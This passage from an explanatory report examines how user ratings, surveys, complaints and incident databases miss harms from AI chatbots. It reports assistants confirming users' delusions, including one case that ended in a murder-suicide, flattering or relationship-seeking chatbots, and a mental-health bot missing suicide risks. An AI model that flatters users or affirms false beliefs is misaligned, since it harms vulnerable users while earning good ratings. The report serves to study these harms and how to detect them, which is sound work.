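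To protect privacy, the researchers had language models read the conversations. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, removed clearly irrelevant ones, such as requests for help with code, leaving 110,233 conversations. Claude Opus 4.5, a larger model, then followed written guidelines to grade each kind of distortion from "none" to "severe".

These grades measure only the potential for distortion, since someone may let Claude write a difficult message to their sister and be glad they did. So when a conversation had moderate or severe potential, Opus also checked the text for signs that the distortion had actually happened.

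| What might be distorted | Typical case of severe potential | How common severe potential was | What counted as a sign that it had happened | How common those signs were |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | Claude confirms a delusion | 0.076% | The user is newly convinced of something false, has acted on it or regrets believing it | 0.048% |
| Value judgements | The user trusts Claude's moral judgement over their own | About 1 in 2,100 | The user took on a value from Claude and regrets it | None found |
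| Actions | The user leaves decisions in many areas of life to Claude | About 1 in 6,000 | The user acted on Claude's guidance and regrets it | 0.018% |

The percentages in the last column are probably too low, because someone who regrets a message may never go back to the chat to say so.

To check the grades for potential distortion, one person labelled 50 conversations on seven scales: the three in the table and four for related conditions, such as how vulnerable the user was. Opus gave the same grade 74% of the time and was within one level 96% of the time. The second figure is weaker evidence than it seems, because a model that always answered "mild" would be within one level of every label except "severe". The check on signs of actual distortion was more limited. The researchers revised the instructions until the model's labels matched their own on a handful of examples, and they found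 no examples to test for value judgements.

Opus also had to decide from the transcript alone whether a belief was false. The doubtful beliefs were most often about what another person thought or felt. If Claude called someone's boyfriend a narcissist, neither Opus nor the human labeller could know whether he was one.

### Thumbs from the convinced and the regretful

Sharma and colleagues applied the same grading to 563,612 conversations that users had rated between October 2024 and November 2025. Of the ratings, 79.8% were thumbs-up. The thumbs-up rate was higher for conversations with moderate or severe potential for each of the three kinds of distortion, so a company that looked for these conversations only among its thumbs-down ratings would miss more than 79.8% of them.

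When there were signs that the distortion had happened, users who had adopted false beliefs still gave more thumbs-up than average, but users who had acted against their own judgement, or taken on values they later rejected, gave far fewer.

Summaries of such conversations help explain the difference. When users regretted sending a message that Claude had drafted, the other person had often rejected or blocked them. Other users had false beliefs, such as that intelligence agencies were watching them. Some of these users had lost money, ended relationships or got into legal trouble, but most still held their beliefs. Users who think Claude has helped them uncover a plot have good reason to click thumbs-up.

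Ratings therefore seem to fall when users recognise the harm, but this is partly a result of the study's definitions. An action or value judgement counted as distorted only if the user expressed regret or something close to it, whereas a belief could count because the user sounded more convinced than before. Users who felt regret would be expected to give worse ratings than users who had become more convinced. If someone sent a damaging message and never regretted it, the study could not count the message as harmful.

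The researchers analysed the conversation leading up to the rated reply, so the regret they found also came before the rating. By the time the user rated the reply, the company could have found the complaint by reading the chat.

Anthropic describes a gap between how users perceive these conversations in the moment and how they experience them afterwards. The gap may well exist, but the study had only one thumbs-up or thumbs-down rating for each conversation and didn't follow up with users. It compared users who had expressed regret with other users, so it can't show that anyone's rating fell. The single rating also had to cover the whole conversation, which might contain a hundred exchanges.

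Users who rate conversations with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down are a self-selected group, and their habits changed during the study. The share of thumbs-up rose from 72.8% in December 2024 to 83.7% in October 2025. Conversations with potential for distortion also became more common over that period, so more of them came from months when users were rating everything more generously. Since no month was above 83.7%, this could explain at most about four points of the difference between their thumbs-up rate and the average, and it can't explain the low ratings from people with regrets.

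The low rating for actions is more reliable than the one for values, because the model used to detect distorted values was never tested on a confirmed example. It suggests that people who return to a chat with regrets do use the thumbs buttons to report them. The result for beliefs is more worrying, because those users had also returned, sometimes after serious losses, and were still pleased.

### A month with a chatbot

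In trials that last several weeks, researchers can ask people about their lives as well as about the assistant. For *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (2025), Fang, Liu and colleagues at MIT and OpenAI had 981 people talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. They randomly assigned participants to use text or one of two voice styles, and to discuss personal topics, impersonal topics or topics of their choice. A companion paper, *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025), lists the existing questionnaires they used to measure loneliness, emotional dependence and problematic use.

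On average, participants became slightly less lonely but spent less time with other people. There was no comparison group without a chatbot, so either change might have happened anyway, for instance because of the holidays. Participants who used ChatGPT for longer each day ended the month lonelier and more dependent on it than lighter users, even after adjusting for their loneliness and dependence at the start. But participants chose how long to chat, and those whose month was going badly may have chatted more.

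Participants who trusted the chatbot more were also more dependent on it. A company that treats high trust scores as a good sign might therefore be looking at its most dependent users, although the study can't show whether trust led to dependence or the reverse. Few people were badly affected, since the average dependence score after the first week was only 1.45 on a scale from 1 to 5.

In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) separated liking an assistant (the pleasure of using it) from wanting it (the desire to keep using it). The two usually go together, but in addiction people can want something more while enjoying it less.

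The researchers made five versions of one chatbot, ranging from cold and formal to warm and relationship-seeking. They used a steering vector, a pattern of numbers added to the model's internal activity to strengthen or weaken one trait. They randomly assigned each of 2,028 British adults to have short conversations with one version every weekday for four weeks. The table compares the relationship-seeking versions with the relationship-avoiding ones, in points out of 100 except in the last row.

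| Measure | Difference |
|---|---|
| How engaging the chatbot was | +11 in the first session, +4 by the twentieth |
| How helpful it was | None detected |
| Mood after a conversation | +2.5 |
| Sadness when conversations ended | +6.0 |
| Wish for AI companionship in future | +5.8 |
| Emotional health after a month | None detected (at most 0.05 standard deviations either way) |

People felt better after talking to the warmer versions, but a month of those conversations did not detectably improve their emotional health. Helpfulness ratings didn't show their growing attachment. Ratings of how engaging the chatbot was became more informative when repeated, because they showed that the warmer versions lost well over half of their initial advantage within a month.

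A direct question about attachment worked quite well, since the answers corresponded to what people did at the end of the study. Participants could then spend extra time saying goodbye to the chatbot, and 44% did. They had rated their sadness at the end of conversations at 66 out of 100 on average, compared with 36 for those who left without a goodbye.

Kirk and colleagues also report that 23% of participants came to want the chatbot more while liking it less, which they call a signal of dependency. That is below the roughly 28% expected if the two changes were unrelated, since 68% of participants wanted the chatbot more over time and 41% liked it less. The randomised comparison is better evidence. For every 23 people given a relationship-seeking version instead of a relationship-avoiding one, about one more person showed this pattern. Even that doesn't prove harm, because the relationship-seeking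 versions didn't make people's emotional health measurably worse.

In their three-week trial, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues randomly assigned 1,364 Americans to a flattering, neutral or challenging assistant, or to none. In session after session, people with the flattering assistant found it more helpful and felt better afterwards than people with the neutral one. But they were slightly less satisfied with their real social lives, at 5.51 out of 7 compared with 5.70, though they spent about as much time with other people. A company that asked only about the assistant would have seen three weeks of good ratings and missed this difference.

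Ratings can also change just because people get used to an assistant. Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026), in *Tailored to you*, had 992 people talk to a chatbot about relationships on five consecutive days. Their ratings of how useful and competent it was, and how close they felt to it, depended more on repeated use than on whether it adapted to them personally. A rise in ratings over a week therefore doesn't necessarily mean the assistant's advice has improved.

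Longer studies tend to lose more participants. About 89% of participants completed Kirk and colleagues' month-long chatbot study, but only 37% of the Character.AI users in *Living with AI Companions* returned to the study after about a year. Among the 439 who returned, sustained companionship with a chatbot predicted lower wellbeing, and 108 had stopped using chatbots altogether. A company that sends follow-up questions only to current users would miss people who had stopped, some of whom may have left because of a harm.

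### When the user no longer sees the problem

Delayed reports are least likely to help when the harm damages the user's own judgement. *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination* (Morrin, 2026) describes a minority of users who drift over days or weeks towards delusions or a suicidal crisis. They may use the chatbot compulsively, sleep badly and withdraw from other people. In one publicly reported case, a 56-year-old man killed his mother and then himself after months of conversations with ChatGPT. He had shared some of the conversations online, and in several the chatbot seemed to agree that his mother was poisoning and spying on him. If someone had asked him then whether ChatGPT was misleading him, he might well have said that it was the only one telling him the truth.

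In the Claude data, too, conversations that could distort users' beliefs usually escalated. Users raised a suspicion, Claude confirmed it, and they built on that, seldom checking it against anything else. These users were probably the least likely to report the harm by the time it was greatest.

Someone reading the transcript can still miss harm. Morrin points out that two people can write similar things in very different states of mind, and that the patients at highest risk sometimes say the least. A user may also stop sleeping while the chatbot's replies contain nothing overtly unsafe.

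Morrin therefore suggests asking people after a conversation how certain they feel, whether they would consider evidence against their view, how agitated they are and how strongly they want to continue. Morrin also suggests finding out later how they slept. Users can answer these questions without recognising a harm, just as they can report which medicines they took. A user who is more certain every day that the neighbours are spying on them, and who now sleeps three hours a night, has reported a warning sign even if they give the chatbot the highest rating.

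Nobody has yet shown that these questions would detect delusions in chatbot users. The accounts from clinics and the press also can't show how common such cases are, or how often the chatbot caused the delusion rather than becoming part of one that was already developing. Morrin proposes that clinicians report suspected cases, patients donate their transcripts, and researchers link these to health records where patients agree.

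### Memory and moving standards

Even people with sound judgement can give misleading answers later. One reason, familiar from research on patients' questionnaires, is recall bias, a systematic error in what people remember. Suppose an assistant tells a man on a blood thinner that he can take ibuprofen, and a doctor later tells him that the ibuprofen caused his bleeding. He may then search his memory for where he got the idea, and remember the assistant's answer as more definite than it was. Another man who took the same advice and stayed well may have forgotten that he ever asked. A survey of both men would make the advice look more strongly linked to bleeding than it was.

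Recall bias should be easier to limit with assistants than with doctors, whose conversations with patients usually aren't recorded. A company could show users the original chat when it asks about harm, so they would have to remember only what they did next and what happened. Asking within a few weeks would help them remember, but it would miss harms that take months to appear.

The other problem is response shift, a change in the standard a person judges by. Patients with a worsening illness sometimes rate their quality of life as highly as before because they have adapted and now expect less. Similarly, a user might rate their dependence on an assistant at 3 out of 10 in both January and June, although by June they consult it about every email. Their idea of normal use has changed, so a 3 in June means more dependence than a 3 in January.

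Researchers can look for response shift with a then-test, which in this case means asking the user in June to rate their January self again. If the user now gives January a 1, their dependence has risen two points by their present standard, even though the original scores show no change. The test relies on memory, so recall bias can produce the same result.

A response shift could also explain the lower social satisfaction in the trial by Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues. The researchers suggest that the flattering assistant may have raised the standard by which participants judged their friends and relatives, who presumably hadn't become less understanding. Such a shift is a measurement problem in most studies, but here it may be the harm itself, because someone who enjoys the same friends less is arguably worse off.

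### Asking the same people more than once

Asking users repeatedly over time could plausibly reveal messages they regret, plans that failed and things that lost their appeal. It could also detect gradual changes in sleep, certainty or contact with friends, if users are asked about these.

The thumbs data can't test this, because researchers would need several reports from the same person about the same conversation. They could recruit 3,000 users who agree to share their chats and to answer questions even if they stop using the assistant. For each user, they would randomly pick one conversation in which the assistant gave personal advice. Two thirds of the users, chosen at random, would rate it the same day, after two weeks and after three months, and say each time what they had done and what had happened afterward. The rest would get only the three-month questions, since repeated questions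 might themselves make people reconsider.

Interviewers who hadn't seen the ratings would then work out whether the advice had left each person worse off. With permission, they would also talk to a friend or relative, and a clinician would assess anyone who seemed to be losing touch with reality. Those people would need help immediately, and helping them would interrupt some of the worst harms the study was meant to measure.

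If the interviewers found harm in 5% of cases, that would be 150 people. This is enough to estimate the sensitivity of the three-month reports to within about 8 percentage points if everyone completed them in full. If only 37% replied, as in the Character.AI study, about 55 harmed people would remain and the margin of error would grow to 13 points. The people who didn't reply might also have been harmed more often, or more badly, than those who did.

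If most harmed users who first gave a thumbs-up report the harm within three months, companies should treat the first rating as provisional and ask again. The Claude data suggest that this happens with regretted messages but not with false beliefs. If so, a second questionnaire would be worth sending after advice about relationships or work. To find people with delusions, a company would have to ask about sleep and certainty instead.

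## Who reports, who stays silent, and what rare harms do to the numbers

Users decide for themselves whether to press a thumbs button or fill in a complaint form, whereas a company that sends out a follow-up survey chooses whom to ask. Most people who suffer harm probably don't report it, which makes harms look less common than they are and hides some more than others. When a harm is rare, false alarms can also greatly outnumber real cases, even if users wrongly flag only one harmless conversation in a hundred.

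### From harm to report

Before a harm leads to a report, the user has to notice it, blame the assistant, know where to report it and choose to do so. Suppose an assistant's bad medical advice harms 1,000 people. With the invented rates below, 12 of them would report it.

| Step | Share who get past it | People left |
|---|---|---|
| Notice that something is wrong | 40% | 400 |
| Blame the assistant | 50% | 200 |
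| Know where to report it | 30% | 60 |
| Choose to report it | 20% | 12 |

None of these rates is tiny, but multiplied together they give a sensitivity of only 1.2%. The man on the blood thinner would notice that his stomach was bleeding, but he might not connect it with a chat ten days earlier, and then he wouldn't report it.

Now suppose the assistant insults another 1,000 people. If 95% notice, 95% of those blame the assistant and the other two rates stay the same, 54 people will report it. The company will get more than four times as many complaints about insults as about medical advice, although both harmed the same number of people. A more visible report button would bring in more of both, but insults would be just as overrepresented.

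### Side effects that nobody reports

Drug regulators also miss harms that go unreported. *Under-reporting of adverse drug reactions* (Hazell and Shakir, 2006) reviewed 37 studies from 12 countries that had looked hard for side effects and checked how many reached the official reporting system. In the median study, 94% went unreported, and the middle half of the studies ranged from 82% to 98%.

That range matters when correcting for under-reporting. If 82% of side effects go unreported, 100 reports represent about 560 side effects, but if 98% do, they represent 5,000.

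Severity increases reporting less than one might expect. For specific serious reactions to particular drugs, the median share of cases that went unreported was still 85%. *Adverse drug reaction management in hospital settings* cites a Canadian study of toxic epidermal necrolysis, a life-threatening reaction in which the skin peels away. Only 4% of the 674 cases had been reported to the national monitoring programme. But at one Australian centre, 71.6% of 81 patients with severe skin reactions had a report.

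Nobody could overlook such a reaction, so the missing reports must have been lost at some step after it was noticed. A likely reason is that people didn't know how to report it or didn't see the point. *Factors Associated with Underreporting of Adverse Drug Reactions by Health Care Professionals* (García-Abeijon, Costa and colleagues, 2023) updates an earlier review, which found that under-reporting was strongly related to health professionals' knowledge and attitudes.

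Patients are even less likely to know about the system. Britain opened its Yellow Card Scheme to patients in 2005, but only 8.5% of adults surveyed in 2009 had heard of it, according to Avery, Anderson and colleagues in *Evaluation of patient reporting of adverse drug reactions* (2011). They also compared 5,180 pat

 reports with 20,949 from health professionals, and only 10.6% of the drug-reaction combinations appeared in both sets.

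Avery and colleagues then looked for signals, which are reactions that people report unusually often for one drug compared with others. Adding the patients' reports to the professionals' produced 47 new signals of serious reactions that the official product information didn't list. It also removed eight that had appeared in the professionals' reports alone, presumably because the extra reports changed the baseline for comparing drugs. A signal is only a reason to investigate, and some of the 47 may have been false alarms.

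Patients took a median of 104 days to report, compared with 28 for professionals, although the delay was missing from more than 60% of patients' reports. Deaths made up 0.7% of patients' reports and 2.6% of professionals' reports, since someone else has to report a patient's death.

A company could look for signals in complaints about assistants in the same way. Suppose 30 of 1,000 complaints about one version (3%) mention delusions, compared with 200 of 20,000 complaints about other versions (1%). Complaints about the first version are then three times as likely to mention delusions. The company can calculate this ratio without knowing how many conversations took place or what fraction of harms people report. But if newspapers had just linked that version to delusions, the ratio could rise without any change in harm.

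### Who clicks the thumbs

Very few conversations get a rating. *Reading Between the Lines* (Nam, Salawa and Chandra, 2025) studied 372 professional programmers who used a coding assistant inside Google. The programmers rated 0.6% of turns, in about 2% of conversations. A language model found negative sentiment in about 7% of their messages, so they expressed annoyance, which isn't the same as harm, far more often than they rated a turn.

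The people who do rate may be unusual, but not always in the same way. Of the ratings that Sharma and colleagues analysed from October and November 2024, about 75% were thumbs-up. Morandi and Viswanathan (2026), in *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback*, cite a product for which only 34% of ratings were positive, although the estimated true quality was 83%. Their explanation is that dissatisfied users are more likely to rate. If q is the share of conversations that satisfy users, and dissatisfied users are k times as likely to rate, then:

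share of ratings that are positive = q / (q + k × (1 − q))

If 83% of conversations satisfy users, and dissatisfied users are 9.5 times as likely as satisfied ones to leave a rating, about 34% of ratings will be positive. The share would also be 34% if only 34% of conversations satisfied users and everyone were equally likely to rate, so the ratings can't show which is true.

Morandi and Viswanathan tested a statistical correction on simulated ratings. The simple average was wrong by 25 to 43 percentage points. Their correction was off by 4 to 13 points with rough information about users' rating habits, and by 22 to 33 points without it. They suggest that a company can get this information from its own feedback, but that seems optimistic because the balance of thumbs-up and thumbs-down depends partly on the quality the company is trying to estimate. Even a perfect correction would measure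 users' satisfaction rather than whether they were harmed.

Neither Sharma and colleagues nor Nam and colleagues say how raters differ from other users in age, health or circumstances, so we can't tell from these studies whether the people most at risk ever use the rating buttons.

### People missing from the ratings

People in crisis may not recognise that anything is wrong. *Delusions and Harms Associated with AI Chatbot Use* compares 95 reports from users with 90 from relatives, friends and others. Clinicians found loss of insight, where a person no longer recognises that they are unwell, in 22% of the users' own reports and 60% of the others. The difference may arise because users without insight don't report, or because relatives write mainly about the most obvious cases. All eight people described as recovered had reported for themselves, while other people made all four reports of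 suicide.

Relatives' reports are incomplete too. The chatbot encouraged harm in 21% of users' accounts but only 1% of relatives' accounts, probably because many relatives hadn't read the chats. A company that collected reports from only one group would miss either the worst outcomes or much of what the chatbot wrote.

Children's own accounts are also scarce. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026) analysed 1,331 incidents involving children, and every account came through a third party such as a journalist, a litigant or a regulator. It also warns that slow harms, such as growing dependence, rarely produce an event that anyone would report. But children can describe their experiences if they have somewhere to do so. In the study of delusions, 12 of the 95 users who reported for themselves were under 18.

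People who stop using an assistant also stop rating it. At Google, programmers who didn't come back in the second month had been somewhat more negative in the first, although the correlation was only 0.15. Nam and colleagues excluded anyone who made ten or fewer requests, which would have removed people who gave up almost immediately. Someone who receives a cruel message that an assistant wrote has no button for reporting it.

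### Complaints and incident databases

The US Federal Trade Commission received 93 complaints about ChatGPT in roughly the year to mid-2025, according to Gizmodo's *'This Was Trauma by Simulation'*. Some people couldn't cancel a subscription or had fallen for a fake ChatGPT site. Others described a puppy that became ill after they followed ChatGPT's feeding advice, skin burns from following its cleaning instructions, and weeks of fear or delusion. One mother, who couldn't find a phone number for OpenAI, wrote that ChatGPT was telling her son not to take his medication.

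Another person accused the company of stealing their "soulprint". An investigator might reasonably dismiss the accusation, but the person also said they were struggling and felt very alone. A complaint can be wrong about what the assistant did and still show that someone needs help.

*Ask ChatGPT* cites a survey in which 10% of users said that following ChatGPT's guidance had harmed them. If 100 million Americans used ChatGPT and 10% had been harmed, the 93 complaints would amount to about one for every 100,000 people harmed. The comparison is very rough, because the survey could include trivial harms and harms from earlier years. But it suggests that the number of complaints to a regulator is almost useless for estimating how common harm is.

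FedScoop reports that the FTC doesn't respond to every complaint but stores them in a database that law enforcement agencies can search. A few detailed complaints about the same practice can be enough for that purpose.

Incident databases depend mainly on news reports. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* says the public AI Incident Database recorded 362 incidents in 2025, up from 233 in 2024. An OECD monitor counted 435 in a single month at the start of 2026, according to Help Net Security's *AI adoption is outpacing the safeguards around it*. These counts are so far apart that at most one of them can be measuring the total amount of harm.

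Editors' choices also affect the counts. The AI Incident Database added 109 incidents between February and April 2026 and 148 between May and July. The second batch included some old incidents and a concentrated collection from Kosovo (Atherton, 2026), and the database's previous summary had described searches of Balkan news for missed incidents (AI Incident Database, 2026). The increase therefore doesn't show that AI did more harm that summer.

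A case has to get past several more people before it enters a database. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) describes this as a funnel in which biases multiply, as in the invented example above. The cases most likely to get through are sudden and dramatic, obviously involve AI, and have an articulate English-speaking victim, so the man's bleeding stomach would be unlikely to get through.

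*AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) proposes dividing the number of incidents by a measure of use, such as miles driven by self-driving cars, and adjusting for reporting delays and public attention. This clearly improves on raw counts. For assistants, though, the best measure of use would be the number of conversations on a given subject, which the companies have.

A legal duty to report could help. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) notes that the EU's AI Act requires companies to report serious incidents involving their most powerful general-purpose systems. But a company can report only the incidents it knows about, so the duty doesn't help with harms that users never noticed or never blamed on the assistant.

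### A million conversations

Even if many more users reported harm, its rarity would make their reports hard to rely on. Suppose that 0.076% of a million conversations are harmful, which is the rate at which Sharma and colleagues found severe potential for distorted beliefs. Assume also that users report 30% of harmful conversations (the sensitivity) and wrongly report 1% of harmless ones (a specificity of 99%). These detection rates are guesses, and 30% is probably too high for thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. In the Google study, only about 2% of conversations got any rating, so to reach 30%, harmed users would have to be at least 15 times as likely as average to leave one.

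| | Harmful | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged by users | 228 | 9,992 | 10,220 |
| Not flagged | 532 | 989,248 | 989,780 |
| Total | 760 | 999,240 | 1,000,000 |

Only about 2% of users' flags identify conversations that are actually harmful. Users wrongly flag one in a hundred harmless conversations, but harmless conversations outnumber harmful ones by more than a thousand to one.

Now suppose a new version doubles the rate of harm. Users would flag 456 harmful conversations and 9,985 harmless ones, so the share of conversations with a flag would rise from 1.022% to 1.044%. To detect a difference between two such shares, p₁ and p₂, with 80% power in a two-sided test at the 5% level, a company needs this many conversations with each version:

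n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

The answer is about 3.3 million. If several conversations come from the same user, the number is higher, because some people flag everything.

Reducing false alarms would help more than detecting a larger share of real harms. Doubling the sensitivity to 60% would cut the number to about 820,000. Raising the specificity to 99.9% would cut it to about 410,000 and make about 19% of the flags correct. Asking about a specific event, such as whether the user needed medical care after following advice, might produce fewer false alarms than asking a general question about safety.

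The calculation also assumes that users' habits stay the same. If users started flagging 1.022% of harmless conversations instead of 1%, the increase would look just like a doubling of harm. A redesigned button could easily cause a larger change. A company therefore has to run both versions of the assistant at the same time, with the same buttons, and assign users at random.

A large company can do this, since ChatGPT alone has hundreds of millions of weekly users, but an outside researcher usually can't. At this rate, the PRISM dataset of 8,011 conversations would contain about six harmful ones, and users would flag about two of them. Reiter writes in *Real-world safety and harms from patient-facing LLMs* that companies treat chatbot feedback as commercially sensitive and don't share it.

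### Flags as a first screen

A flag that is wrong 98% of the time can still be useful. In the first example, 228 of the 10,220 flagged conversations are harmful, while a random sample of the same size would contain about eight harmful ones. At ten minutes per conversation, experts would need about 1,700 hours to read all the flagged ones, roughly a year's work for one person.

Experts make mistakes too. If they recognised 90% of the harmful conversations and cleared 95% of the harmless ones, they would flag 205 real cases and 500 false alarms. They would need a second reading, or a conversation with the user, before judging any one case harmful.

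Another option is to combine users' flags with a transcript classifier. Suppose the classifier catches half of the harmful conversations, wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones, and makes mistakes unrelated to the users' mistakes.

| Conversations flagged by | Harmful | Harmless | Flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users | 228 | 9,992 | 2.2% |
| The classifier | 380 | 9,992 | 3.7% |
| Either | 494 | 19,885 | 2.4% |
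| Both | 114 | 100 | 53% |

Reviewers could start with the conversations that both the user and the classifier had flagged, then work through the rest as time allowed. But users and the classifier would make some of the same mistakes. Both might flag an angry but harmless argument about politics, and both might miss a calm conversation about ibuprofen that led to harm.

Some evidence suggests that users and models detect different errors. In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) took real conversations in which users had complained about a reply and had models revise the reply with and without the complaint. When only the revision based on the complaint fixed the problem, a model acting as judge chose that revision 34% or 54% of the time, depending on which model had written the revisions. However, a model also labeled whether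 the problem was fixed, and on real conversations its labels agreed only weakly with human ones. The errors also weren't necessarily harmful.

Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues (2026), most of whom work at Slingshot AI, used classifiers and experts together in *Beyond Simulations* to check Ash, the company's mental health chatbot. Insel's *Chatbot Safety* gives the numbers at each stage. A language model flagged 800 of 20,000 real conversations for a possible risk of suicide or self-harm. Ash's own safety classifier had already caught 456 of them. Clinicians reviewed the others and found 80 with a real risk. Ash had responded appropriately in 77 of those and missed three.

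Ash ignored a risk in at least three conversations, but there may be more, because clinicians didn't review the 19,200 conversations that the language model had cleared. If Ash ignored a risk in one in 2,000 of those, there would be about ten more. The audit checked whether Ash offered help, but not whether users accepted it or came to harm.

Reiter describes a Danish study by Olsen and colleagues that searched psychiatric notes from September 2022 to June 2025 and found 38 cases, among fewer than 0.1% of the patients, in which chatbot use appeared to have caused harm, for example by strengthening a delusion. Unlike a classifier, the doctors had met these people and could see how they were doing. But the search could find a case only if the patient was in psychiatric care, the chatbot came up and somebody wrote it down. The true number is therefore probably higher, although in some cases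 the illness may have driven the chatbot use.

The overlap between two detectors can help estimate how many harmful conversations both missed. In the example, users flagged 228 harmful conversations, the classifier flagged 380, and both flagged 114. If the two work independently and experts have confirmed which flags are right, the estimated total is 228 × 380 / 114, or 760 harmful conversations. Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake in much the same way, by marking some and counting how many of them turn up in a second catch. This method takes far less work than reading the conversations that neither detector flagged, of which only about one in 3,700 is harmful.

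The method fails for harms that neither detector could catch. If the man never mentioned his blood thinner in the chat and never connected the bleeding with the chat, neither he nor the classifier would flag the conversation. A hospital could find him by asking every patient with a bleeding stomach what they had taken and whether an AI assistant had told them it was safe.
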